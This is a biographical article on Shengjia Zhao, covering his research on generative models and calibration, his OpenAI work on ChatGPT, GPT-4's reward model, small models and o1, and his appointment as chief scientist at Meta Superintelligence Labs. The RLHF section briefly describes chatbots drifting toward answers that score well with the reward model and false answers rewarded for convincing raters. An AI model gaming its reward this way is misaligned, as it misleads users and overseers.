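# Shengjia Zhao: from Stanford and OpenAI to chief scientist of Meta Superintelligence Labs

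## Tsinghua and Stanford: education and research up to 2022

Shengjia Zhao is a machine-learning researcher and, since July 2025, the chief scientist of Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI division. He studied computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing until about 2016 and received his doctorate from Stanford University in 2022. He worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from 2022 until he moved to Meta in June 2025.

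Zhao's early research was on generative models, which learn the patterns in their training data well enough to produce new examples. Later in his doctorate he turned to calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. He went on to build language models at OpenAI. These are neural networks that learn from text to predict what comes next, which lets them write and answer questions. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work.

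### Education and first papers

Zhao was still at Tsinghua when he began publishing with Stefano Ermon, the Stanford computer scientist who later supervised his doctorate. He posted their first joint preprint, *Closing the Gap Between Short and Long XORs for Model Counting*, on December 30, 2015. The version that appeared at the AAAI conference in 2016 lists him in Tsinghua's computer science department, with a Tsinghua email address. *Adaptive Concentration Inequalities for Sequential Decision Problems*, published later that year, also lists him at Tsinghua but gives a Stanford email address, so he was probably on his way to California by then. IQ.wiki's *Shengjia Zhao* dates his bachelor's degree to 2016, which fits these affiliations, though it is a weak source that misdates the founding of Meta's lab.

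Both papers concern how much one can safely conclude from random samples. Model counting means finding how many settings of yes-or-no variables make a logical formula true. A common shortcut adds random parity constraints, each requiring a particular subset of the variables to contain an even (or an odd) number of ones. Every constraint removes about half of the solutions, so the number of constraints at which no solution remains gives an estimate of the count. Long constraints, involving about half of the variables, give strong guarantees but are too hard for the solving software to handle. Zhao and colleagues proved that when the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of variables *n*, a length on the order of log *n* is both necessary and sufficient.

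The paper on concentration inequalities covers experiments in which the researcher looks at the data to decide when to stop. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample total strays from its expected value, holds only for a sample size chosen in advance. Zhao and colleagues simulated 1,000 random walks with no drift, and about a quarter of them crossed the 5 percent Hoeffding limit at some point in the first 100,000 steps. None crossed the paper's own limit, which holds for any stopping rule and is wider by a factor that grows extremely slowly.

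Zhao completed his Stanford dissertation, *Uncertainty and information for machine learning powered decision-making* (2022), under Ermon, with Chelsea Finn and Tengyu Ma also on the committee. In a talk notice from the University of Illinois Grainger College of Engineering, *Uncertainty and information for ML-driven decision making* (2022), he reported that by March he had published 22 peer-reviewed papers at leading conferences, five of them chosen for oral presentation, and had received several merit-based fellowships, which he did not name.

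### InfoVAE

The best place to see Zhao's work on generative models is a paper about the variational autoencoder, which pairs two neural networks. The encoder takes a data point *x*, such as an image, and returns a probability distribution *q(z|x)* over a short list of numbers *z*, the hidden code. The decoder takes a code and returns a distribution *p(x|z)* over images. The designer also fixes a simple prior *p(z)* over codes, usually a standard bell curve. After training, one draws a code from the prior, passes it to the decoder and gets a new image. Training maximizes a quantity known as the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, averaged over the data:

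$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))$$

The left-hand term rewards accurate reconstruction of the image from its code. The right-hand term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It penalizes codes that stray from the prior.

Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoVAE*, traced two faults of these models to this objective. One is that the encoder may infer codes badly, meaning that *q(z|x)* ends up far from the distribution over codes that the decoder implies for the image *x*. Their proof uses a dataset of only two points, −1 and 1. If the encoder pushes the code for 1 toward plus infinity and the code for −1 toward minus infinity while narrowing both distributions, the decoder will rarely confuse the two points, and the reconstruction term will grow faster than the penalty. The objective and the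 error in the inferred codes then both grow without limit.

The problem grows with the number of dimensions. If a model misplaces an *n*-dimensional bell curve by ε in every coordinate, the divergence is *n*ε²/2. The same error per coordinate therefore adds far more to the divergence across all the pixels of an image than across ten code numbers, so a network too small to get both right will model the codes poorly.

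The model may also make no use of the code. This happens with very flexible decoders such as PixelCNN, which builds an image pixel by pixel. If the decoder can reproduce the whole data distribution whatever code it receives, the code carries no information about the image. The correct inference for every image is then the prior, so an encoder that always returns the prior makes no error. The ELBO is at its global maximum, and training gives no reason to store information in *z*.

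The remedy of Zhao and colleagues was to turn both implicit preferences into explicit weights:

$$-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)) - \mathbb{E}_{q(z)}[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(x|z)\,\|\,p(x|z))] + \alpha I_q(x;z)$$

Here *q(z)* is the distribution of codes over the entire dataset, and *I* is mutual information, the amount that a code reveals about its image. The weight λ sets how strongly the codes as a whole must match the prior, and α sets how much the model should rely on them. Up to a constant, the same objective can take a form closer to the ELBO:

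$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(x|z)] - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))] - (\alpha+\lambda-1)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z))$$

When α = 0 and λ = 1, the last term vanishes, leaving the standard variational autoencoder. Setting α + λ = 1 gives the β-VAE, an earlier variant with a single adjustable weight on the penalty. A β-VAE with a large λ therefore needs a negative α, which penalizes the model for using its code. When α = λ = 1 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence replaces KL in the last term, the formula becomes the adversarial autoencoder.

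That substitution matters in practice because the KL divergence between *q(z)* and the prior is hard to compute, but drawing samples from both is easy. Zhao and his coauthors preferred to replace it with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of samples through all their moments. They proved that the right solution remains optimal after the swap for any fixed amount of mutual information, provided α is below 1. Their main comparison used α = 1, which the proof does not cover, so that setting is supported only by the experiments.

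The experiments on real data all used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. With a simple decoder and training sets of 500 to 50,000 images, the ELBO consistently produced codes more spread out than the prior, especially when the training set was small. When trained on 500 images, the standard model reconstructed its training digits sharply but generated poor new ones, a sign of overfitting, whereas InfoVAE's reconstructions and new digits were of similar quality. With a PixelCNN decoder, the standard model's codes contained almost no information about the images, and a classifier using them to recognize digits did no better than random guessing.

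Zhao and colleagues also compared four ways of regularizing the codes by how well the model predicted held-out digits, with lower scores being better. MMD scored 80.76, a method based on Stein gradients 81.47, adversarial training 82.21 and the ELBO 82.75. The ELBO's last place is a little surprising, since it is the only one of the four that optimizes a bound on this quantity. The margins are small, though, and PixelRNN, an earlier model, had reached 79.2. When the code had few dimensions, a plain autoencoder with no regularization gave better features for classification than MMD did. The paper makes a good case that the objective is at fault, but results on one dataset of digits are limited evidence that the remedy works more widely.

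dblp's *Shengjia Zhao*, a bibliography of computer science, dates the paper's conference publication to AAAI 2019. In the meantime Zhao had worked on a related question, what generative models do with combinations they have never seen. The Ermon Group, in its summary of that NeurIPS 2018 paper, describes an approach borrowed from cognitive psychology: the authors trained models on carefully designed sets of images and recorded when the models produced new attributes or new combinations of attributes.

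### Calibration for individuals

Around 2020 Zhao's research shifted from generating data to producing probabilities that people can act on. Such probabilities can be right on average but wrong for particular groups. Suppose a bank's model gives each of 200 borrowers a 20 percent chance of default, and 40 of them default. The model is calibrated on average. But if 35 of the defaults come from the 100 borrowers under thirty and only 5 from the 100 older ones, the forecast is much too low for the younger group and much too high for the older one. Older borrowers then pay for more risk than they carry, and any young borrower who notices the error has good reason to apply for another loan.

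A model can be required to be calibrated for specific groups, but someone must choose the groups first, and some depend on facts the model never sees. In *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020) asked for calibration on every input. They worked with numerical outcomes, where a forecast is a probability distribution and the true value falls at some percentile of it. If the forecast is correct, that percentile is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Average calibration requires this only across the whole population, while individual calibration requires it for each input *x*.

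An ordinary forecaster, which always gives the same answer to the same input, can meet the individual standard only by stating the exact true distribution. Zhao and his coauthors proved that no finite amount of data can confirm that it has done so, since a dataset usually holds just one outcome for each input.

They got around the obstacle by randomizing the forecast. The forecaster first draws a number *r* uniformly between 0 and 1, then places its distribution so that the true value should fall at the *r*-th quantile. If the true value is 10 and the forecast is a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the curve should center on 10 for *r* = 0.5, on 9 for *r* = 0.84, and on 11 for *r* = 0.16. Any one forecast may be too high or too low, but the direction of the error is random, so no person or group consistently gets forecasts that err in the same direction. The quantile condition can be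 checked with data because it involves only the single observed outcome and the known *r*. It also implies approximate calibration for every sufficiently large group, including groups that nobody specified.

Averaging the random forecasts for one person removes the guarantee. A useless forecaster can also satisfy it by ignoring the input and reporting *r*, so Zhao and colleagues also trained for sharpness, meaning forecasts concentrated near the truth. This kind of calibration conflicts with sharpness and greatly reduces it when the outcomes themselves are noisy. The method therefore suits outcomes that the input nearly determines, where the uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned.

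Experiments supported this. On a public dataset of neighborhood crime rates, putting more weight on individual calibration almost always reduced error for the worst-treated groups but made the forecasts vaguer. The usual fix, adjusting a model's probabilities after training, reduced only the average error. In a simulation, a bank used forecasts to decide whether to approve credit. The individually calibrated forecaster, which randomizes its forecasts, earned the bank more than an ordinary one when customers looked for the bank's mistakes and exploited them, but less when customers applied at random.

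A patient or a traveler may reasonably dislike a forecast that depends on a random draw. In 2021, Zhao and Ermon published an alternative called hedging, in which the forecaster backs the stated probability with a side payment that depends on the outcome. Ermon Group's *A Mechanism Design Alternative to Individual Calibration* gives the example of Alice, who is considering a $100 flight to a conference that is worth $200 to her, but only if the plane is on time. She should fly if the chance of that is above 50 percent. If the forecast is 60 percent but the true probability is 40 percent, she will fly and lose $20 on average. With hedging, a wrong forecast need not leave her worse off than she expected from it.

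### Calibration for decisions

A decision can depend only on whether a probability is above or below one half, rather than on its exact value. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) uses this observation to define calibration for problems in which a model assigns probabilities to many classes.

The strictest standard for such problems is distribution calibration, which requires that, among all inputs given the same list of probabilities, each class occurs as often as predicted. The number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of classes, and so does the amount of data needed to check them. Weaker standards, such as calibrating only the probability of the most likely class, are feasible but guarantee little to someone using the predictions to make a decision.

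Suppose a missed skin cancer counts as a loss of 10 and a needless treatment as a loss of 1. If a model predicts a 5 percent chance of cancer, the expected loss is 0.5 without treatment and 0.95 with it, so the clinic doesn't treat. But if 12 percent of such patients have cancer, the average loss is 1.2 without treatment and would have been 0.88 with it. The clinic has chosen the worse option and expected less than half of the actual average loss.

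Decision calibration rules out both errors on average. Write *a* for the action that a given rule picks once it has the model's prediction, and ℓ for the loss from an outcome and an action. A model is decision calibrated for a set of losses if, for every loss in the set and every rule that is optimal under some loss in the set,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\hat Y, a)] = \mathbb{E}[\ell(Y, a)]$$

where *Ŷ* is an imaginary outcome drawn from the model's own prediction and *Y* is the real one. Anyone can compute the left side before the outcomes are known. Two guarantees follow. A decision-maker who takes the action that looks best under the prediction does at least as well, on average, as with any other rule in the set, and the loss she expects is the loss she gets.

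Older calibration standards are special cases. Calibrating the most likely class protects exactly those users who either name a class or answer "I don't know", and distribution calibration protects users with any loss function. The main theorem of Zhao and colleagues covers an intermediate case, users who choose among at most *K* actions. For them, the data needed to check a model, and to correct it if it fails, grows only polynomially in *K*, in the number of classes and in the required precision. The correction does not increase the model's squared error, apart from sampling error.

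The algorithm relies on the fact that a user with *K* actions divides the space of possible predictions into *K* regions with flat boundaries. It searches for the division in which predictions and outcomes disagree most, shifts the predictions in each region by the average error there, and repeats until they no longer disagree much in any division.

The researchers tested the method on about 10,000 images of skin lesions in seven categories. They drew 500 loss functions at random, each with three actions, and compared expected with actual losses. About five rounds of correction narrowed the gap more than Dirichlet calibration, an established method, and accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, the benefit shrank as the number of classes grew to 1,000 and overfitting became more likely, though Dirichlet calibration degraded much more.

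The promise has two limits. It applies to the clinic's patients as a whole, and the authors warn that a doctor cannot make it to any one patient. The theorem also covers only how much data is needed, not computing time. Finding the worst division is hard, so the experiments used a smoother problem that gradient descent can tackle, but without a guarantee of finding the worst case. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) credits the 2021 work with escaping the exponential need for data, then shows that decision calibration itself is computationally inefficient. That limits the theory more than the practice, since the approximate search worked on both image sets.

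### Comparing distributions by their effect on decisions

Decision calibration concerns whether predicted and real outcomes differ in any way that matters to a user. "Comparing Distributions by Measuring Differences that Affect Decision Making", which Zhao wrote with Abhishek Sinha, Yutong He, Aidan Perreault, Jiaming Song and Ermon, addresses the same question for any two distributions. dblp lists the paper under ICLR 2022, a leading machine-learning conference.

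Take a decision task with a loss, and let *H(p)* be the lowest average loss that anyone can achieve with a single action when outcomes come from the distribution *p*. If *p* and *q* call for different actions, then someone who faces an equal mixture of the two must compromise, and the compromise costs something. In its simplest form the difference between *p* and *q* is that cost:

$$D(p,q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(p)+H(q)\big)$$

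If the task is to guess a number and the loss is the square of the error, the best guess is the mean and the expected loss is the variance. For two distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 2, the expected loss is 1 when it is known which distribution applies. For an equal mixture of the two, the best guess is 1 and the expected loss is 2, because each mean is 1 away from the guess, which adds 1² to the variance of 1 within each distribution. The two distributions therefore differ by the increase in expected loss, 2 − 1 = 1.

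A coin that lands on −1 or 1 can be told apart from a bell curve of mean 0 and variance 1 after a few draws. But the difference between them is 0 here, because the best guess is 0 for both and their mixture also has variance 1. The same holds for any two distributions with equal means and variances, whatever their shapes, since knowing which one produced a draw doesn't improve the guess.

A different loss gives a different result. If the task is to state a full probability distribution and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happens, *H* becomes Shannon's entropy and *D* becomes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 only for identical distributions. The freedom to choose the loss makes the method attractive but also risky, since a badly chosen loss will hide differences that someone else cares about.

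In his dissertation, Zhao grouped this work under the name "utilitarian information theory" and illustrated the need for it with intercepted messages in a secure code. By Shannon's measure, the messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, but no one with limited computing power can extract it. Zhao therefore redefined entropy, information and divergence in terms of what a given decision-maker can do with them. In Bayesian optimization, the search for the best design when each trial is expensive, methods using the new measures needed about a tenth as many trials as those using Shannon's.

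## OpenAI, 2022 to 2025: ChatGPT, GPT-4 and reasoning models

Zhao joined OpenAI in June 2022, the year he finished his doctorate, and stayed for three years. NDTV's *From OpenAI To Meta* gives his title as Member of Technical Staff and his dates as June 2022 to July 2025. An AI-generated summary at the top of the same article gives 2023 as the end date, which is wrong because OpenAI credited him on models it released in 2024 and 2025. Gurman and Wagner (2025) reported in *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team* that Meta signed him on June 27, 2025, along with his colleagues Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi and Hongyu Ren, so the end of June is a better date for his departure than July.

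The broadest description of Zhao's work at OpenAI comes from Meta, his next employer. In a memo to staff on June 30, 2025, introducing 11 new hires, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called Zhao a co-creator of ChatGPT, GPT-4, "all mini models", GPT-4.1 and o3, and wrote that he had led synthetic data at OpenAI. CNBC obtained the memo and published it that day, as Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune, and Wired covered it in *Here Is Everyone Mark Zuckerberg Has Hired So Far* (2025). Meta is not a neutral source on its own recruits, but most of these claims can be checked against the credits OpenAI publishes with its models.

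### ChatGPT and post-training

OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT that November in a blog post that lists the company as its author and thanks 87 people at the end, with Zhao twelfth. John Schulman and Barret Zoph come first, followed by ten people in alphabetical order by first name, ending with Zhao, so his position doesn't indicate his rank. The alphabetical order stops after him, so the first twelve may well have been a core research team, though OpenAI didn't label them as one.

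In *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*, Wagner (2025) called Zhao a co-author of the "original ChatGPT research paper". OpenAI never published such a paper, so Wagner probably meant the ChatGPT announcement. The nearest equivalent is the paper on InstructGPT, an earlier model trained by almost the same method. That paper came out in March 2022, before Zhao joined OpenAI, and he is not among its authors.

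ChatGPT started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which OpenAI had finished training in early 2022. Pre-training, the first and largest stage, teaches a model to continue text. A model with only pre-training may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Later stages, called post-training, turn such a model into a useful assistant. For ChatGPT, post-training began with people whom OpenAI called AI trainers. They wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. The language model then learned to imitate the assistant's side.

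Good examples are slow to write, and recognizing a good answer is easier than producing one. So OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had trainers rank them. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, each with a better and a worse answer.

These pairs train a second network, the reward model, which takes a conversation and an answer and returns a single number *r*. In the InstructGPT method, the scores of two answers *A* and *B* imply a probability that a person prefers *A*:

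$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Training adjusts the scores so that this probability is high for the answers people chose. If *A* scores one point more than *B*, the model predicts that people will prefer *A* about 73 percent of the time. With a two-point lead, the figure is 88 percent. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer would not change it.

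The last step is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The chatbot writes an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization makes high-scoring answers more likely, a little at a time. In simplified form, the InstructGPT method maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_0(y|x))$$

where π is the chatbot in training, π₀ is the version that had only imitated examples, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The penalty is the same KL divergence that Zhao had studied in variational autoencoders. It matters because a reward model is only reliable on answers that resemble the ones people ranked. Without a penalty, the chatbot can drift toward odd answers that score well and that no person would like. OpenAI went through the whole process several times, collecting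 new comparisons as the chatbot changed.

Some of ChatGPT's best-known faults come from this procedure. The chatbot became wordy because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. OpenAI also acknowledged that reinforcement learning had no source of truth. A false answer could therefore score well if it convinced the people ranking it.

### GPT-4 and the reward model

Zhao's most specific credit is as "Reward model lead" in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which lists him among 23 core contributors under "Reinforcement Learning & Alignment". He also appears in three smaller groups: twelve people credited with the flagship training runs, ten who built the infrastructure for using models to grade answers, and nine who evaluated ChatGPT. He is not credited for pre-training, long context, vision or deployment.

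By 2023 the reward model was learning from comparisons made by GPT-4 as well as from human rankings. OpenAI added these comparisons to reduce made-up facts in tasks such as summarizing a given text. GPT-4 answered a prompt and then, in a separate pass, listed any statements in the answer that the text did not support. If it found some, it rewrote the answer without them and checked the new version in the same way. If the new version passed, OpenAI added both versions to the reward model's training data, with the rewrite marked as the better answer. OpenAI also used GPT-4 as a classifier that followed written rules, for instance to reward refusals of harmful requests and discourage refusals of harmless ones.

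Such pairs are a form of synthetic data, meaning training data that a model produces. They connect Zhao to synthetic data work, which Zuckerberg said he led, but the GPT-4 credits list a colleague, Rapha Gontijo-Lopes, under "Synthetic data". Zhao may have taken over that work later. None of OpenAI's credits for the models in this section names him as the synthetic data lead, so the claim depends on the memo.

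The report also covers calibration, Zhao's doctoral subject. On a multiple-choice test, the pre-trained GPT-4's confidence closely matched how often it was right, but the match was noticeably worse after post-training, a process Zhao had led a central part of. This is easy to understand from the reward model's formula, which rewards what people prefer and has no term for honest probabilities, though OpenAI did not trace the loss to the reward model in particular.

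### Small models and synthetic data

Large models are expensive to run, but synthetic data can pass some of their ability to smaller, cheaper ones. Suppose a large model answers a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right three times. A program checks each result against the known answer and keeps only the three correct solutions, including their working. Repeating this over many problems produces far more worked examples than people could write. The small model then trains on these examples, much as ChatGPT trained on human ones.

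When a program can't check the result, a reward model or another language model has to do the filtering. This is the weak point, because the small model learns any mistake the filter misses. Variety is also a problem, because a large model asked for a million exercises tends to return many near-copies, from which the small model learns little.

Zhao's strongest credit for a small model is on GPT-4o mini, where he was one of eight "Leads". OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) gave its price as 15 cents per million input tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), over 60 percent less than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The new model replaced GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT and scored 82.0 percent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 77.9 percent for Google's Gemini Flash and 73.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku. OpenAI described filtering the pre-training data and using human feedback but didn't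 mention synthetic data, so it is unknown how much of GPT-4o mini's ability came from larger models.

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with two smaller versions, mini and nano. The mini version scored 87.5 percent on MMLU, slightly above the 85.7 percent scored by GPT-4o, the company's full-size model from the year before. OpenAI lists Zhao as one of 39 "Research core contributors", after four research leads. This supports Zuckerberg's claim that Zhao was a co-creator of GPT-4.1, if "co-creator" means a member of the core team.

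### Reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI credits Zhao as one of 21 "Foundational Contributors" under "Reasoning Research", a group that includes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Seven people are listed separately under leadership, and another 47 are "Core Contributors". Wagner wrote of over 20 "foundational researchers", which is the right number but not quite the right title. The list is alphabetical and doesn't show who did what. Zuckerberg left o1 out of his memo's description of Zhao, which is odd because this credit is much more distinctive than the one for o3.

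Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* reported that o1 could work out whether 20 pairs of six-sided dice can add up to 250. They can't, because 20 pairs are 40 dice, each shows at most 6, and 40 times 6 is 240. Writing the steps down helps because the model can then do one easy step at a time, each building on the last, instead of doing them all at once.

Earlier models could also write out steps when asked, mostly in imitation of human explanations. With o1, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported, large-scale reinforcement learning taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. OpenAI has not published the algorithm, but the basic idea is standard. The model attempts a problem *x* many times. Each attempt *y*, with all its steps, earns a reward *R* of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The simplest method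 then changes the model's parameters θ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

where *b* is the average reward on that problem. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, *b* is 0.25. Each success then has a weight of 0.75 and becomes more likely, while each failure has a weight of −0.25 and becomes less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing, so the problems have to be neither too easy nor too hard.

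Nobody needs to grade the individual steps. A habit such as checking a sum or abandoning a failing approach becomes more common if chains of thought that contain it reach the right answer more often. In a talk for the OpenAI Forum, three o1 contributors described how the model had learned in this way to split problems into steps and correct its own errors. The method also supplies the source of truth that ChatGPT's training lacked, at least in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. It is less clear what to reward in an essay or in advice to a friend.

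OpenAI's early results placed o1 in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and among the top 500 US students on AIME, a qualifying exam for the national mathematics olympiad. In tables OpenAI later published with GPT-4.1, o1 solved 74 percent of the 2024 AIME problems and GPT-4o solved 13 percent. OpenAI made all these measurements itself, but small differences in testing cannot explain a gap that wide.

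The same training worked on a small model, o1-mini, which OpenAI (2024) released on the day it announced o1. The company had concentrated o1-mini's pre-training on science, technology and mathematics, then put it through the same reinforcement learning as o1. It scored 70.0 percent on AIME, close to o1's 74.4 percent, but only 60.0 percent to o1's 77.3 percent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions that require more knowledge. Reinforcement learning had improved the small model's reasoning but could not supply facts it had never learned.

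OpenAI (2025) listed Zhao as one of eight people under "Training" for o3-mini. Together with GPT-4o mini, this is good evidence that what Zuckerberg wrote about mini models is right in substance, but the documents don't fully support the word "all". OpenAI's o1 credits have no separate heading for o1-mini, and its o4-mini credits are too broad to show what anyone did.

That last list, for o3 and o4-mini, has nearly 400 names in alphabetical order with no headings, so it confirms only that Zhao contributed to the release. The main advance in o3 was scale. OpenAI (2025) used about ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning as before, let the model reason for longer, and found that performance was still rising. It also used reinforcement learning to teach both models when to search the web or run code.

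Reasoning models have developed quickly. In January 2025, o3-mini solved about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, using a programming tool. Within two years, OpenAI had withdrawn even the newer o3 and o4-mini from ChatGPT.

### "Co-creator of ChatGPT"

News reports soon repeated the language of the memo. NDTV called Zhao a co-creator of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and VentureBeat called him a "co-creator of GPT-4". The Decoder was more specific, reporting in *ChatGPT and reasoning model expert becomes Chief Scientist at Meta’s Superintelligence Labs* that he had helped build ChatGPT's first training pipeline, core training methods for GPT-4 and the o-series of reasoning models, but it cited no source. The credits support the GPT-4 claim for post-training and the o-series claim for o1 and o3-mini. The ChatGPT claim is plausible because he is among the first twelve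 names in the acknowledgments, but they don't list anyone's role.

Zhao belonged to the teams that made these models, so "co-creator" is accurate, but it is misleading if it suggests two or three founders. By the same standard, ChatGPT has up to 87 co-creators and GPT-4 more than 200, and Zuckerberg used the word for several other recruits in the same memo, including Ren and Yu. The term also doesn't distinguish between leading the work on GPT-4's reward model, which OpenAI credited to Zhao by name, and being one of nearly 400 contributors to o3.

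## Meta since June 2025: the appointment, the reported near-departure and the Muse models

Zhao joined Meta as Mark Zuckerberg was starting the company's AI work over. Meta had released its Llama 4 language models in April 2025 to a lukewarm reception, and critics accused the company of manipulating test results. A Meta AI executive who has since left denied that the company had trained its models on test questions (Fortune, 2026).

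That month Zuckerberg asked Alexandr Wang, who ran the data-labeling startup Scale AI, for advice. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) summarizes an October 2026 podcast in which the two men described the exchange. They spoke by phone for about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. Wang mainly advised him to rely on a small number of very talented people and to be willing to start from scratch. Zuckerberg was unhappy with where Llama 4 was heading and was ready to rebuild the team.

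In June 2025 Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI and hired Wang, according to Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg details Meta's superintelligence plans* (2025). He became Meta's first chief AI officer. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, considered this risky because Wang is not a computer scientist and many of Meta's AI scientists had already left. Wang's background also meant that much of the lab's scientific direction would have to come from someone else.

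### Hiring and the founding of the lab

Fortune reported that Meta signed Zhao on June 27 with three OpenAI colleagues, including Jiahui Yu, who had led the Perception team. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, compared the loss of staff to a break-in at home. Press reports put Meta's offers to top researchers at $100 million or more, usually spread over several years. These figures come from rumors and unnamed sources and describe the upper end of the range, so they are weak evidence of Zhao's own terms.

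Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) three days later, in the memo that praised Zhao's work at OpenAI. The new division combined Meta's existing AI teams, including its fundamental research group, FAIR, with "a new lab" to develop the next generation of models. Wang was to lead MSL with Nat Friedman, an investor and former chief executive of GitHub, who took charge of products and applied research. The recruits named in the memo, including Zhao, came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

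### The appointment of July 25

On July 25, 2025, Zuckerberg announced on Threads that Zhao was chief scientist of MSL. He wrote that Zhao had co-founded the lab and had been "our lead scientist from day one", and that Meta had decided to "formalize his leadership role" now that recruiting was going well and the team was coming together. Zhao would "set the research agenda and scientific direction for our new lab", working directly with Zuckerberg and Wang.

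The announcement also credited Zhao with several breakthroughs, including "a new scaling paradigm" (quoted in *Meta names Shengija Zhao as Chief Scientist of Superintelligence Labs*, 2025). Zuckerberg probably meant reasoning models, which improve with more computing power for reinforcement learning and for thinking before they answer. Many researchers worked on o1 with Zhao, so the description fits a group's work better than one person's.

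The phrase "from day one" is harder to check. Wagner reported that Meta had been looking for a chief scientist for months, which suggests the formal post was still open when Zhao arrived. He could have led the research informally in the meantime, and four weeks is a short time for the distinction to matter much. Wagner also wrote that Zhao would report to Wang. Zhao could still work directly with Zuckerberg under that arrangement, but it places him one step lower than the announcement might suggest.

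Meta already had a chief scientist, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who had been at the company for over a decade. He would keep the title within FAIR, according to a person familiar with the matter. He too would report to Wang. LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta.

### The reported return to OpenAI

In late August 2025 the Financial Times reported that, within days of joining Meta, Zhao had threatened to quit and return to OpenAI. He had signed paperwork for the move, according to The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025), a summary of the newspaper's account. Four people familiar with the matter said Meta responded by giving him the title of "Chief AI Scientist". If they were right, the episode took place in the 28 days between his signing with Meta and the announcement of his appointment.

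Wired had separately reported part of the story. Gizmodo's *Meta’s Already Bleeding AI Talent Two Months Into Hiring Spree* summarizes that report, which said Zhao tried to return to OpenAI before Meta announced his appointment and signed employment papers. Two newsrooms therefore reported the attempt and the paperwork, although they may have spoken to some of the same people. The claim that Meta used the chief scientist title to keep him has weaker support because it comes from four unnamed people in one newspaper's report.

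Returning to OpenAI was a realistic option that summer, since Avi Verma and Ethan Knight both did so after less than a month at Meta. A Meta spokesperson told Gizmodo that it is normal for some people to decide to stay in their current job during an intense recruiting process.

Another spokesperson, Andy Stone, responded to the report about Zhao by saying that Zhao had co-founded MSL and had held a leadership role from the start. As The Decoder observed, this doesn't contradict the reports that he nearly left. Meta did attack other claims in the Financial Times article, about relations between Zuckerberg and Wang, as "manufactured tension without basis in fact".

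Zuckerberg attributed the timing of the formal appointment to progress in recruiting, while the newspaper's sources attributed it to Zhao's threat to leave. Both could be true, since a company that already regards someone as its lead scientist has good reason to make the title official when he is about to leave. Stone's reply conflicts only with the stronger claim that Meta created a leadership role to keep him.

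### The chief scientist's place in the lab

Wang reorganized MSL on August 19, 2025, in Meta's third restructuring of its AI work in as many months. His memo divided the lab into four groups. The table follows the accounts in ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups* and Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?*

| Group | Work | Heads |
|---|---|---|
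| TBD Lab | Training and scaling Meta's largest models | Alexandr Wang |
| FAIR | Long-term fundamental research | Rob Fergus and Yann LeCun |
| Products and Applied Research | Turning models into products | Nat Friedman |
| MSL Infra | Data centers and hardware | Aparna Ramani and Amir Frenkel |

The right-hand column does not include Zhao. Goldman (2025), in *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’*, wrote that Zhao would lead the research team as chief scientist and was one of four group leaders reporting to Wang. The two versions are hard to reconcile if "the research team" means FAIR, which had its own heads, but easier if Zhao directs research without running any of the four groups.

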